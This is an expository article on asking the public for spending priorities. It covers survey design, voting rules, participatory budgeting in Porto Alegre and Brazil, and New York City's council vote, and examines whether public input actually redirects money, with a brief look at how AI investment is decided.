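# Asking the public what AI should solve, and whether the answers change what gets built

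## What it means to ask for priorities and to act on the answers

Public priority-setting means asking people what a budget, a research programme or a technology should deal with first. Governments, charities and companies do it through surveys, interviews, votes and organised discussions. The best-known form is participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and choose projects for part of a public budget. It started in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989 and has since spread to more than 7,000 jurisdictions (Flanigan and Volić, 2026, *The New Mathematics of Democracy*). Public authorities also bring together small groups of residents to study an issue and recommend what to do. The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* counts 733 such exercises between 1979 and 2023, nearly all in OECD member countries, which are mostly wealthy. More recently, governments and AI companies have begun to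 ask people what they want from artificial intelligence.

For any of these exercises, we can ask whether the public's priorities differ from those of the people who would otherwise decide, and whether asking the public redirects any money or work. A town may learn that its residents want something quite different from what its engineers want, and still build what the engineers wanted. Or residents and engineers may agree from the start, in which case asking can't change much, even if the town follows the result faithfully.

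An elicited priority is what people say should come first when asked. An expert agenda is the set of priorities that officials, researchers, funders or companies announce, or reveal by what they fund and build. A mismatch is a measured difference between the two. It is hard to measure because elicited priorities depend a good deal on how people are asked.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is an open question, which people answer in their own words. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Among those who were read a list of five issues, 58% picked the economy. Among those who had to name an issue themselves, only 35% named the economy, and 43% gave an answer that was not on the list. People who heard the list could also name other issues, but only 8% did, as Pew's *Writing Survey Questions* reports. So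 a problem left off the list will look like one that hardly anyone has. However, people skip open questions more often because typing an answer takes more effort than ticking one, as Pew's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* explains.

Wording matters as much as the choice of options. In January 2002 Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and domestic policy won by 52% to 34%. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", domestic policy lost by 33% to 52%. The specific, vivid option won even though the broader category containing it had lost. Order also affects answers, as people filling in a form favour the top of a list and people on the telephone favour what they heard last. To test the effect of layout, Pew Research Center (2019) ran a randomised experiment on 4,581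 American adults, comparing a tick-all-that-apply list with a separate yes-or-no question about each item. Pew found the separate questions more accurate and now generally avoids tick-all lists.

Ranking forces people to put one thing above another, but someone still has to combine the rankings. Flanigan and Volić give an example in which eleven voters rank four options and the top priority depends on the counting rule. One voter ranks them A, C, B, D and another A, C, D, B; four voters rank them C, A, B, D and five B, D, A, C. Option A beats each of the others head to head. Option B wins if a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one, because B then has 20 points to A's 19. Option C wins if the option with the fewest first places is repeatedly eliminated and its ballots go to those voters' next choice. In a database of about 3,000 real elections, however, the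 head-to-head and elimination rules produce the same winner more than 99% of the time.

Unlike these methods, knapsack voting makes people consider cost, because each voter may choose any set of projects whose total cost is within the budget. A voter then has to decide, for example, whether one new playground at $100,000 is worth more than repairs to two old ones at $50,000 each. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) compared knapsack ballots with ordinary ballots, which let voters approve a fixed number of projects, in 17 local budget votes, mostly in the United States. The same people filled in both ballots. The average project they approved on the ordinary ballot was significantly more expensive than on the knapsack ballot in 13 of the votes, and significantly cheaper in two.

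Gelauff and Goel are careful not to treat this as proof that a budget limit makes people thrifty. In several of the votes, people's most expensive choice cost more under the budget limit. Much of the overall difference seems to come from the end of the exercise, when a voter has a little money left and only a cheap project will fit. The extra arithmetic doesn't seem to be a burden, at least online. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) found that voters took about as long as with an ordinary ballot.

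Most towns that hold a vote on projects fund the most popular project, then the next, until the money runs out. Suppose 100 people vote on how to spend $100,000. Sixty live in the north of the town and forty in the south, everybody votes for all five projects on their own side, and every project costs $20,000. The north gets all five of its projects and the south gets none. The Method of Equal Shares, which cities in Poland, Switzerland and the Netherlands have tried since 2023, gives each voter an equal share of the budget, here $1,000, and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. The northerners have $60,000, enough for three projects, and the southerners have enough for two. Flanigan and Volić report that in the Polish town of Wieliczka, 18% of voters got nothing they had voted for under this rule, against 28% under the usual count. *Komitee Equal Shares*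 (2025) describes a similar comparison for a fund of about 380,000 Swiss francs. The usual count would have funded 35 projects using individual votes, or 33 using votes from group discussions. The rule the committee used, which combined both kinds of vote, funded 43 cheaper ones.

Deliberation changes what a selected group of people know before they answer. In Zeguo, a township in eastern China, organisers divided 257 residents into small groups, moderated by schoolteachers, to discuss the pros and cons of 30 infrastructure projects for several hours. The 230 who remained at the end of the day chose 12 projects, according to Stanford Magazine's *It's Their Call*. Their choices show what residents want after hearing the arguments, which may differ from what neighbours who did not take part want.

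The answers also depend on who takes part. People who accept an invitation to deliberate tend to be older and better educated than average, so organisers commonly invite a large random sample, then choose among those who volunteer by lottery, with quotas for characteristics such as age and district. Participatory budgeting rarely has any such correction. Anyone eligible may vote, and Gelauff and Goel note that usually only a small part of the eligible population does.

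### From answer to effect

Several steps separate a person's answer from a new sewer. Someone writes the question, someone combines the answers, a decision-maker adopts the result, someone funds the work, and a contractor or department carries it out. The process can fail at any of these steps. Before a budget vote, for instance, officials or volunteers price, merge and discard residents' proposals. Flanigan and Volić think this stage has immense power over the outcome, and researchers have studied it far less than the vote.

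The effect of public input depends heavily on what the decision-maker has promised. A budget holder must act on binding input but may ignore advisory input. In Zeguo, the local people's congress approved the residents' list, with 84 of 92 deputies in favor, but it could have refused. Participatory budgeting comes closer to binding when the authority sets the money aside before the vote.

Font, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking participation*, followed 571 proposals from 39 participatory exercises that Spanish local governments ran between 2007 and 2011. In 2014 they searched the records and held 162 interviews, then sorted the proposals into those the council had carried out, those it had changed or carried out in part, and those it had dropped. For example, they counted a proposal as changed when residents had asked for an activity on weekdays and the council ran it only at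 weekends. They counted a promise without action as a failure.

The features of a proposal had the strongest influence on whether a council carried it out. Councils favoured proposals that were cheap, fitted existing policy, and already had the support of their own politicians and civil servants. The design of the participation process also mattered. Councils carried out more of the proposals that came from participatory budgeting, and more of those from exercises with facilitators, outside experts and good information. The municipality's size, wealth and experience with public participation made no difference.

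### Redirection and the counterfactual

That last finding makes it risky to treat implementation as a measure of influence. The governing politicians and responsible civil servants completely agreed with 78% of the Spanish proposals, though Font and colleagues warn that their measure may overstate this agreement. The study doesn't show how many of those proposals the council would have carried out anyway. Its stated aim was to trace what became of proposals, not to measure the net effect of participation.

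Redirection is a change in spending or work that would not have happened without the public's input. Identifying it requires knowing what the authority would have funded or built if nobody had asked. Agreement between a public list and a budget is much weaker evidence, because the money may have been going there already. In Zeguo, all 30 projects came from the town's own to-do list, so officials had at least considered the 12 that won. The residents' rejection of another town square and several roads is more telling. If the town would otherwise have built those, the residents redirected money to sewage treatment and a park, but the vote alone can't establish what the town would have built.

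Another difficulty is that money is fungible, so whoever controls a budget can offset a public decision about one part of it by changing the rest. Suppose a town has a budget of $5 million, and its chief official plans to spend $2 million on schools and $3 million on everything else. The town lets residents decide how to use $1 million of the budget, and they vote to spend it all on schools. The official still controls the other $4 million and now spends only $1 million of it on schools, which leaves total school spending at the $2 million originally planned.

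| | Schools | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody votes | $2 million | $3 million |
| Residents vote $1 million to schools and the official keeps to the plan | $3 million | $2 million |
| Residents vote $1 million to schools and the official cuts the same amount | $2 million | $3 million |

Reports that residents chose schools and that $1 million of their money went to schools would be accurate, but the schools have exactly what they would have had without a vote. If an official offsets as much as possible, the vote changes school funding only when residents give schools more than the official had planned to spend on them. If the official had planned to spend $600,000, they could have cut only that amount, and the vote would have added $400,000 to school funding.

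Real budget holders partly behave this way. The best-measured case comes from American state lotteries, whose profits many states earmark (reserve by law) for education. States spend far more on education than their lotteries bring in, so legislators could cancel out the whole earmark by cutting other education funding, and standard economic reasoning predicts that it will have no effect. But *Does Earmarking Matter?* found that a dollar with the earmark raised education spending by about 36 cents more than a dollar without it. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) estimated that 50 to 70 cents of an earmarked dollar reached school districts, against about 30 cents of a dollar that went into the state's general fund. The difference, roughly 20 to 40 cents, is the effect of the earmark itself and is close to the first paper's estimate.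 The rest of the dollar either would have gone to schools anyway or ended up elsewhere.

The offset can also appear in a related budget line. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* found that when states earmarked lottery money for higher education, their appropriations for it rose by about 5%, but their grants to students in financial need fell by about 12%. The appropriations alone would have made the earmark look like a success. A fair test of redirection has to look at the whole budget, and preferably compare it with those of similar places that never held a vote.

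### Who sets AI priorities now

In AI, the budget holders are mainly companies and their investors. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital investment in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, as they build data centres and other infrastructure for AI (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion, and the four together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Some of that money goes to things other than AI. A separate measure, private investment in AI in the United States, was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

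Governments spend much less than this on AI. Stanford HAI estimates that the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI grants and contracts from 2013 to 2024, including $5.9 billion in 2024. At their 2026 rate, the four companies spend $5.9 billion in about three days. European governments committed roughly $3.7 billion in contracts over the same period, excluding grants, for which comparable records don't exist.

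The agencies that distribute American public funding for AI have quite different purposes. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, and the National Science Foundation each awarded about 40% of the grant money in 2024. The Department of Defense awarded 74% of the much smaller sum that went through contracts and similar agreements. Charitable foundations also fund AI projects.

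An agency or a foundation could let the public decide part of a grant programme, much as a town does with part of its budget. Public input on a company's capital spending remains advisory unless the company binds itself to follow it or a law compels it to. Customers also influence companies through what they buy, but those who can spend more have more influence, and purchases show demand only for things already offered for sale. Purchases are therefore different from asking the public for its priorities, though companies might describe them as constant consultation.

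## Participatory budgeting in Brazilian cities

Brazil's two-decade military dictatorship ended in 1985, and the 1988 constitution gave municipalities more money and responsibility for local services. Also in 1988, the Workers' Party, a left-wing party with roots in trade unions and neighbourhood associations, won the city government of Porto Alegre, a southern state capital of about 1.3 million people. It had campaigned on giving residents, especially the poor, a direct say in city spending (Marquetti, Schonerwald da Silva and Campbell, *Participatory Economic Democracy in Action*, 2012). The mayor's office still drafted the budget and the elected city council still voted on it, but the new government let residents help draft the investment budget, which pays for new works and equipment. The first meetings took place in August 1989.

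### How Porto Alegre's process worked

The city government and local communities divided Porto Alegre into 16 regions, and the process soon settled into a yearly cycle. In March, residents met without officials to collect demands. In April, each region held an open assembly where the mayor's office accounted for the previous year's projects and residents elected delegates. Small meetings elected one delegate for every ten people, and meetings of more than a thousand elected one for every 80. The delegates spent the next two months learning the technical rules and discussing needs with neighbourhood groups. At a second assembly, each region chose its priorities from a fixed list of themes, such as sewage, housing, street paving, education and health. It also elected two members of a city-wide budget council. From 1994, assemblies on subjects such as transport and the local economy also sent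 members to the council.

The budget council had just under 50 members and met at least once a week. By the end of September it had set the citywide priorities, and the mayor sent the budget to the legislature, which usually passed it with few changes. The council then divided the money among the regions and published a booklet listing every approved project, so anyone could check whether the city had built it.

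City Hall, not residents, decided how much money the council could divide. *Case Study 2* (Wagle and Shah 2003), a World Bank note on the city, also reports council members' complaints that officials ran the meetings, held back some information as too technical, and left them little time to consult their neighbours. Critics charged that City Hall was using the council to endorse plans it had already made.

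To divide the money, the council used a formula that combined residents' ranking of a theme with the region's need for it and the region's population. Wagle and Shah give the figures for street paving in 1997. Each region received a grade of up to 4 on each criterion, and the council weighted the grades:

points = 3 × need + 2 × population + 3 × residents' ranking

Extremo Sul, a region of 20,647 people, had a measured paving need of 80%, compared with 0.14% in Centro, the downtown region of 293,193 people.

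| | Extremo Sul | Centro |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Population | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Residents' ranking | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Total points | 26 | 11 |
| Share of the city's 262 points | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| New paving | 1,985 metres | 840 metres |

If Extremo Sul's residents had given paving no priority and nothing else had changed, their region would have had 14 of 250 points, enough for about 1,120 metres. Their ranking therefore gained them about 865 metres of road. Centro got 840 metres that its residents had not asked for, purely on the other two criteria. The final list of works deliberately combined residents' wishes with official measures of need, to favour poor areas.

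Participants were also poorer than the city as a whole, which is unusual for voluntary meetings. In 2002, 39% of those at the assemblies lived in households earning no more than twice the minimum wage, compared with 23% of the city's households. Attendance rose from under 1,000 in 1990 to over 14,000 in 1996.

During the 1990s these residents mostly ranked sanitation, street paving and housing highest. After 2000 sanitation was rarely among their top priorities and paving ranked lower, while housing came first nearly every year. Marquetti and colleagues think this happened because the city had largely dealt with sewers and roads but failed to deal with housing.

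These residents probably wanted different things from what the city used to build. The political scientist Rebecca Abers found that the process moved money from tunnels, bridges and football stadiums to smaller neighbourhood works, according to Ferreira's 2022 master's thesis at the University of São Paulo, *Efeitos da Experiência de Orçamento Participativo no Brasil*. Marquetti and colleagues counted 3,323 works the city had finished or begun in the regions between 1990 and 2004, and poorer regions received more of them per head.

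Porto Alegre's history alone can't separate the effect of the assemblies from the effect of the party that ran them. The Workers' Party had promised an "inversion of priorities" in favour of poor neighbourhoods, and it might have moved money there without asking anyone. The growth in sewer coverage is also hard to attribute to the assemblies, because the department that laid the pipes had its own budget and charged users for the service. Estimates of that growth differ. Marquetti and colleagues report that the share of households with a sewer connection rose from 70% in 1989 to 83% in 2001, whereas Wagle and Shah report that coverage rose from 46% to 85% of the population by 1996.

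### What happened to budgets across Brazil

More than 200 other Brazilian municipalities adopted the practice at different times, and many later dropped it, so researchers can compare places with and without it. Gonçalves (2014), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, followed 3,650 areas from 1990 to 2004. An area was usually one municipality, though Gonçalves merged places that had split since 1970 to keep the boundaries constant. In 228 of the areas, participatory budgeting ran for at least one four-year mayoral term. The basic equation was:

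share of budget = area effect + year effect + β × participatory budgeting + controls

The area effect accounts for permanent differences between places, such as geography, and the year effect accounts for changes across Brazil in each year. The controls are the mayor's party, the size of the total budget and a separate trend for each state. β is the extra share of the budget that goes to, for example, health and sanitation when a place uses participatory budgeting.

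The places that adopted participatory budgeting were richer, more urban and better educated than those that didn't. Gonçalves therefore repeated the estimate twice, first comparing adopters only with non-adopters that had similar incomes, and then comparing adopters with each other, using the differences in when they started and stopped. The table shows the changes in spending, in percentage points of the total budget, and in infant deaths per 1,000 infants.

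| Areas compared | Health and sanitation | Housing and urban works | Education and culture | Infant deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,650 | +3.3 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −2 |
| Adopters and similar non-adopters | +2.0 | −1.2 | −0.5 (not significant) | −1 |
| Adopters only | +1.2 | −1.2 | −0.3 (not significant) | −1 |

A rise of 2 to 3 percentage points is about 20 to 30% of the average share that went to health and sanitation in 1990. Total spending per head did not change, so the money came from elsewhere in the budget. The fall in infant deaths is about 5 to 10% of the 1990 rate, but in the two narrower comparisons it is significant only at the weak 10% level.

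Gonçalves concludes that participatory budgeting brought spending closer to what residents wanted. This fits sanitation well but housing poorly, since Porto Alegre's residents often ranked housing first, yet the budget category that includes it shrank. Most municipalities did not systematically publish their residents' rankings, so Gonçalves had to infer national preferences from Porto Alegre and some others.

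Redirected money also can't explain most of the estimated fall in infant deaths. Based on Gonçalves's coefficients, moving 3.3% of a budget into health and sanitation would prevent about half a death per 1,000 infants, a quarter of the full-sample effect. The rest would have to come from using existing health and sanitation funds more effectively. Gonçalves thinks this is plausible because residents knew what the city had promised and monitored the public works.

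An earlier study of Brazil's 220 largest cities, Boulding and Wampler's *Voice, Votes, and Resources* (2010), was less encouraging about outcomes. Cities with participatory budgeting spent a slightly higher share of their budgets on health and education, but the study found little evidence that this improved measurable well-being.

Wampler later reached a more favourable conclusion with Touchton. *Brazil let its citizens make decisions about city budgets. Here's what happened* (Wampler and Touchton, 2014) summarises a study of Brazil's 250 largest cities, over 120 of which adopted participatory budgeting between 1990 and 2008. Adopters spent more on education and sanitation. In cities that had used participatory budgeting for more than eight years, infant mortality was almost 20% lower, after allowing for other political and economic factors. The effects were stronger under Workers' Party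 mayors.

Ferreira took up the question because studies outside Brazil, including those of New York, had found much weaker effects than studies in Brazil. The thesis covers more than 5,000 municipalities from 2000 to 2012. It first checks whether municipalities that did not adopt participatory budgeting can be used to estimate what adopters would have spent without it. For that comparison to work, spending in the two groups should have moved in parallel before adoption. Across the whole country, it did not do so for any category of spending.

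Ferreira then matched each adopter with three non-adopters of similar income, education and population. With this matching, the earlier trends did run parallel for nearly every category. In the matched group, participatory budgeting raised the shares for health and sanitation by about 0.6 points and for housing and urban works by about 0.5 points, and lowered education's share by about 0.5 points. The health and sanitation result did not hold in all of Ferreira's further checks.

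### Why the estimates differ

The studies cover different periods. In 1991 fewer than 20% of Brazilian households were connected to a public sewer, so residents had an obvious request to make and cities had much left to build. Between 1990 and 2004 the share of municipal budgets spent on health and sanitation rose by ten percentage points nationally, mostly in places that never held an assembly. By the time Ferreira's data begin, every municipality was spending much more on health, which left less for residents to change.

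Gonçalves and Ferreira also disagree about how municipal accounts classify street paving. Gonçalves says it usually comes under health and sanitation, because cities pave a street when they lay its sewers. Ferreira puts it under housing and urban works. The difference matters because paving was so popular. Housing and urban works, very often paving, came first in 38 of the 44 published lists of residents' choices that Ferreira collected from 23 municipalities. If Gonçalves is right, some of the increase in health and sanitation spending went to paving.

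The finding that infant mortality fell sharply after eight years has a different weakness. Of the 248 cities in Ferreira's data that adopted participatory budgeting, 167 dropped it at some point, and the average city kept it for less than six years. Cities that kept it for more than eight years probably had sound finances and committed politicians, either of which could have reduced infant deaths without any assemblies.

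A similar problem affects all the estimates, because the mayor alone decides whether to adopt participatory budgeting. A mayor determined to build sewers may introduce it and build the sewers in the same term, and the assemblies will then appear to have caused the spending. Controlling for the mayor's party helps only a little. Between 2001 and 2004, 78 of the 186 municipalities with Workers' Party mayors used participatory budgeting, and Gonçalves notes that the others typically had weak finances or had to govern in coalition. So even within the party, the mayors who adopted it tended to have more money to invest and more freedom to decide how to spend it.

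The more trustworthy estimates compare similar cities, or the same cities at different times. In these estimates, participatory budgeting raised the share of the budget spent on health and sanitation by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Its effect on infant mortality is much less certain.

### How much residents decided, and how much the cities built

Even a shift of one or two points is large compared with the money that residents controlled. Wampler writes in *A Guide to Participatory Budgeting* that most programmes let residents decide only on new capital spending. There is little evidence that residents made meaningful decisions about the rest, though many programmes claimed to open the entire budget. Wampler and Touchton put the residents' share at 5 to 15% of the total budget, while Ferreira puts it at 2 to 5%. In 1996–98 Porto Alegre allocated $201 per resident through the process, compared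 with $42 in Belo Horizonte and $11 in Recife, mainly because the other two cities had heavier debts and payrolls.

If residents controlled 5% of a budget, they could have directly produced Gonçalves's full-sample rise of 3.3 percentage points only by moving two thirds of their money into health and sanitation from other uses, and only if the mayor offset none of it elsewhere. This seems unlikely. Mayors probably also changed the rest of the budget, either because they wanted to anyway or because the assemblies had shown them what voters cared about. Ferreira suggests the second explanation. If this is right, asking people can redirect more money than they formally control.

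Approval also did not guarantee that a project would be carried out. A Brazilian municipal budget authorises spending but does not oblige the mayor to spend, so even a project that had passed through the assemblies, the council and the legislature was not strictly binding. Marquetti and colleagues report that Porto Alegre carried out all the projects in the first two years and about 95% in the late 1990s. After a financial crisis began in 2000, the rate fell to 90%, then 80%, 77% and 68%, before recovering to 77% in 2004.

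These figures include works still in progress, which may be why other accounts are more negative. The World Economic Forum's *This city's budget is decided by its citizens* reports that thousands of projects approved in the 1990s and early 2000s were still pending years later. By Marquetti and colleagues' figures, the city had left at most about 700 projects unstarted by 2004.

Smaller cities often did worse. In Monte Alegre, in Minas Gerais, about 47% of the demands residents approved in 2008 went unmet for lack of money. In São Gonçalo, near Rio de Janeiro, the city government prioritised paving and did not carry out the winning health and sanitation projects. Ferreira, who gathers these cases, also cites a review of 43 publications which concluded that most programmes never became established enough to get the majority of approved works built.

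City governments also completed some kinds of projects more often than others. Between 1989 and 2016, Porto Alegre completed about 90% of the winning projects in sanitation and in paving and lighting, but only 67% of those in education. A paved road is visible to voters and, once finished, needs much less than a school, which needs staff for as long as it stays open. Ferreira suspects that mayors chose the approved projects that were simplest and brought them the most credit. If so, the education share may have fallen partly because cities neglected what residents had asked for, and not because residents cared little about schools.

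### Why the practice declined

The number of Brazilian cities of more than 50,000 people with participatory budgeting peaked at 137 in 2004 and fell until at least 2016, according to *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* The article's main explanation is financial. The national Fiscal Responsibility Law of 2000 tightened the rules on municipal finances. Cities could not easily cut salaries or debt payments, so they cut investment, which fell by 21.7% between 1998 and 2004. Other national rules reserved part of each city's revenue for health and education. Residents had often asked for both in their assemblies, but reserving the money left them less to allocate.

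Workers' Party politicians and officials said in interviews that cities could still pave streets and build pavements, but that projects that required buying land or finding outside funds were likely to outlast the mayor's term. They said residents who had spent evenings choosing such a project did not see it built, and mayors got little credit for consulting them.

The statistical evidence partly fits this account. Between 1997 and 2016, cities that devoted more of their budget to investment were more likely to keep participatory budgeting once they had it, but no more likely to adopt it. Cities with larger budgets per head were more likely both to adopt it and to keep it. These are correlations, and cities that keep investing may differ from others in many ways, but they suggest that participatory budgeting lasts longer where there is investment money to decide on.

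The other explanation is that the Workers' Party lost interest. Before 2003, having a Workers' Party mayor raised the probability that a city used participatory budgeting by 78 percentage points. From 2003, when the party took the presidency, the difference was only 35 points. The party's 2002 platform had proposed a national participatory budget, but the idea disappeared from its documents after the election. Some scholars think the party had used the practice to win national power and no longer needed it. Another argument is that the party had allied with centrist and centre-right parties to win, and these parties had less patience for assemblies that bypassed elected councillors.

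*Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* argues instead that the disappointment began with mayors and residents and spread upwards. Its best evidence is that parties of every kind abandoned the practice, including those with no stake in the Workers' Party's national strategy. Still, the Workers' Party had been by far the strongest promoter, and in office it did nothing to encourage cities to continue. Peru, by contrast, made participatory budgeting compulsory for municipalities. The two explanations are compatible, since a party has less reason to promote a policy that its mayors can no longer deliver.

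In Porto Alegre the Workers' Party lost the city government in 2004, after four terms. The next administration kept the assemblies because they were too well known to abolish, but Marquetti and colleagues report that the number of projects and the share carried out dropped sharply. According to the World Economic Forum article, large new federal funds for infrastructure also came with no requirement to consult residents, so the biggest works no longer went through participatory budgeting. In 2017 a later administration suspended it for two years, citing a lack of money and the need for reform.

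### Where it stands in 2025 and 2026

Porto Alegre has since revived the process on a small scale. *Proposta Orçamentária para 2025*, the city government's budget bill, set aside R$20 million for residents' demands. This was the fourth consecutive year with such a reserve, and the amount was double the first year's. By comparison, the city spent R$3.39 billion on health and R$1.88 billion on education in 2025 (Prefeitura de Porto Alegre, 2026).

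The reserve therefore equals about 0.6% of the health budget and comes to less than $3 per resident, compared with $201 in the late 1990s. The two per-resident figures may not cover quite the same things, because departments can also meet residents' demands from their ordinary budgets, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. In the city's four-year plan, Prefeitura de Porto Alegre's *Plano Plurianual (PPA) 2026-2029*, Mayor Sebastião Melo promises to keep listening to residents through participatory budgeting and other channels.

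The national trend is less clear. A researcher calculated in 2012 that participatory budgeting would disappear from Brazil by 2024 if it kept declining at the same rate, but it has not. Ferreira lists 194 municipalities using it in 2013–2016, up from 125 in the previous four years, but the two figures come from different sources and may not be comparable. Porto Alegre's home state, Rio Grande do Sul, also runs a related vote, in which residents choose priority projects for its 28 regions and the state government reserves money for the winners each year. The vote began in 1998, and *Consulta Popular 2026/2027* describes the latest round.

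## Participatory budgeting in New York City

In Brazil the mayor decides whether to hold assemblies and controls nearly everything else in the budget, so researchers struggle to separate the residents' influence from the mayor's. New York's process is smaller and easier to observe. Each of the 51 City Council members receives $5 million a year to spend on physical improvements in their own district. In 2011 four members began letting residents allocate part of this money, and by 2017 residents were voting in 31 districts. Public records list what every member funds, so researchers can compare a member's spending before and after adopting the vote, and can compare it with the spending of members who never held one.

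### How the vote works

The cycle runs from October to June (New York City Council, *Participatory Budgeting*, 2017). Residents suggest ideas at autumn meetings. Over the winter, volunteers called budget delegates work with city agencies to turn the ideas into proposals and choose which ones go on the ballot. District residents aged 11 or over may vote in the spring, and the winning projects enter the city budget in June. A project must be physical infrastructure in a public space, cost at least $50,000 and last at least five years. The first year's winners included park lighting, security cameras and computers for an after-school programme, according to The Nation's *Participatory Budgeting Hits New York City*.

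In *Shifting Priorities*, a summary of their research on the city, Hagelskamp and Schleifer stress two further rules: participating members put between 20% and 50% of their $5 million to the vote, and they allocate the rest after seeing the result. A member who puts the usual $1 million to the vote still controls $4 million and can use it to offset the residents' choices, so a test of whether the vote redirects spending has to cover the whole $5 million.

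Every New York council member gets the same sum and spends it in their own district, so no money moves between districts. Porto Alegre's formula gave extra money to poor regions.

### Two studies of the same records

The full study behind that summary, by Hagelskamp, Silliman and colleagues (2020), covers the members' capital allocations from 2009 to 2018. The researchers compared districts before and after they adopted the vote, and with districts that had not adopted it. They used multi-level regression, which accounts for the fact that a district's budgets tend to be similar from year to year. Hagelskamp and Schleifer give the average yearly changes in dollars. In the right-hand column of the table, we add together their figures for the two kinds of housing.

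| | Housing separate | Housing combined |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | +$300,000 | +$300,000 |
| Streets and traffic | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Public housing | +$250,000 | |
| Housing preservation and development | −$200,000 | |
| All housing | | +$50,000 |
| Parks and recreation | −$350,000 | −$350,000 |

The increases in the left-hand column total $650,000, or 13% of a member's $5 million. This is a large shift for a vote that usually covers 20% of the money, or $1 million. To produce it on their own, residents would have had to spend about two thirds of that $1 million differently than the member would have, and the member would have had to offset none of the change with the rest of the budget.

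Calabrese, Williams and Gupta (2020), in *Does Participatory Budgeting Alter Public Spending?*, used the same city's records and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that districts with a vote funded more projects than districts without one, and that these projects were smaller on average. But they found no shift in spending between policy areas, for example from parks to health, and no rise in the total spent in each district.

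Calabrese and colleagues consider these results consistent with patronage, in which politicians use public money to please as many groups as possible. On this view, a council member who holds a vote gives up very little, because the member still controls most of the money and many small projects please more people than a few large ones. They conclude that the vote makes members' political use of these funds more efficient without changing what the funds are for.

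The number of projects is weak evidence of patronage, and Calabrese and colleagues concede that it has another possible explanation. Members typically cap the vote at $1 million, so anyone who wants to fund more than one or two projects has to fund small ones, whether or not they are interested in patronage. The 70 capital projects that won in 2026 cost an average of about $350,000. Hagelskamp and Schleifer add that an official who spreads money widely may be trying to be fair, or may have noticed what residents like. The case for patronage therefore depends mainly on the claim that policy areas did not shift, on which the two teams disagree.

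### Why the results differ

The two teams set out their positions side by side in *Thad Calabrese and Carolin Hagelskamp are debating*, published by bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. Hagelskamp and Schleifer's main example is housing. The city's records separate public housing, which is for the poorest New Yorkers, from housing preservation and development, which covers affordable homes for people on low to middle incomes. The money goes to two agencies. Calabrese and colleagues combined both into one category and found no effect on housing.

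We should expect that from Hagelskamp's figures. A gain of $250,000 and a loss of $200,000 leave a net change of $50,000, or 1% of a member's budget, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. The separate categories are better for judging whether residents redirect money, because taking money from one group of tenants and giving it to another is a real change, even if both amounts count as housing spending.

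However, the housing categories can't explain the whole disagreement. In Hagelskamp's estimates, roughly $600,000 a year moves between categories. Combining the two kinds of housing hides about $200,000 of this. The other $400,000, which mostly moves from parks to schools, should still be visible, but Calabrese and colleagues didn't find it.

The extra year of data may explain some of the rest. Hagelskamp and colleagues included budgets up to fiscal year 2018, one year more than Calabrese and colleagues. Only four districts took part in 2013, compared with about 30 in the final years, so one late year adds far more information about participating districts than an early one. An effect of the same size could therefore be statistically significant in the longer series but not in the shorter one. If so, Calabrese and colleagues simply had too little data to detect a shift, and their claim that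 the vote does not reallocate spending would go too far.

On the other hand, a finding that appears only when researchers add one year, or divide the budget more finely, deserves some suspicion. With more categories, it is more likely that one of them changes by chance. The five changes are also not independent evidence, because in a fixed budget more money for schools means less for something else. The obvious next step would be to rerun the Calabrese analysis with the extra year, then with the housing categories separated, to see which change matters.

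### What the studies can show about cause

Even if the shift is real, the vote may not have caused it. Council members choose whether to hold a vote, as mayors do in Brazil, so a newly elected member who cares about schools may introduce the vote and spend more on schools in the same year.

The full title of the Hagelskamp study therefore says that participatory budgeting "is associated with" the increases. In NYU Steinhardt's publicity, *Research on Participatory Budgeting Highlights Community Priorities in Public Spending*, Schleifer, who worked for the public-engagement organisation Public Agenda, said the study was among the first to establish that giving people a voice "actually changes how public money gets spent". The study's design doesn't support such a strong claim. The Calabrese study doesn't prove that the vote had no effect either, since changes in the members' own priorities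 could have cancelled out its effect.

Two other studies have better comparison groups, though they address different questions. Shybalkina and Bifulco (2019), in *Does Participatory Budgeting Change the Share of Public Funding to Low Income Neighborhoods?*, compared districts that adopted the vote with districts that adopted it later. Later adopters are a better guide to what would have happened without a vote, because they eventually chose one too. Funding for the second-poorest group of neighbourhoods increased more in adopting districts than in later adopters, but funding for the poorest group did not. So the vote may well move money within a district, though apparently not to the poorest neighbourhoods.

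In *The impact of pork-barrel capital funding in schools*, Rothbart, Schwegman and Shybalkina (2021) treated the vote results as something like a natural experiment, because whether a school's project wins depends partly on things that have little to do with the school's finances or teaching. Winning increased the money a school received from council members, but they found no evidence that the money improved the school's finances or performance.

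This is the strongest evidence that the vote affects who gets money. If members had fully offset each result by withholding other grants from the winning school, the school would have gained nothing. But the evidence can't settle the argument about policy areas, because the money the winning school gained may have come from other schools.

### How members respond to the result

Hagelskamp and Schleifer report that, in confidential interviews, some council members said the ballot had inspired them to fund additional projects or to spend more in areas that residents liked. Others said they had used the money they still controlled to counterbalance the residents' choices. These reactions push spending in opposite directions, so a small average effect could hide large effects in individual districts. Some members also thought the vote had led to investments they would not otherwise have made,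 while others saw few new ideas.

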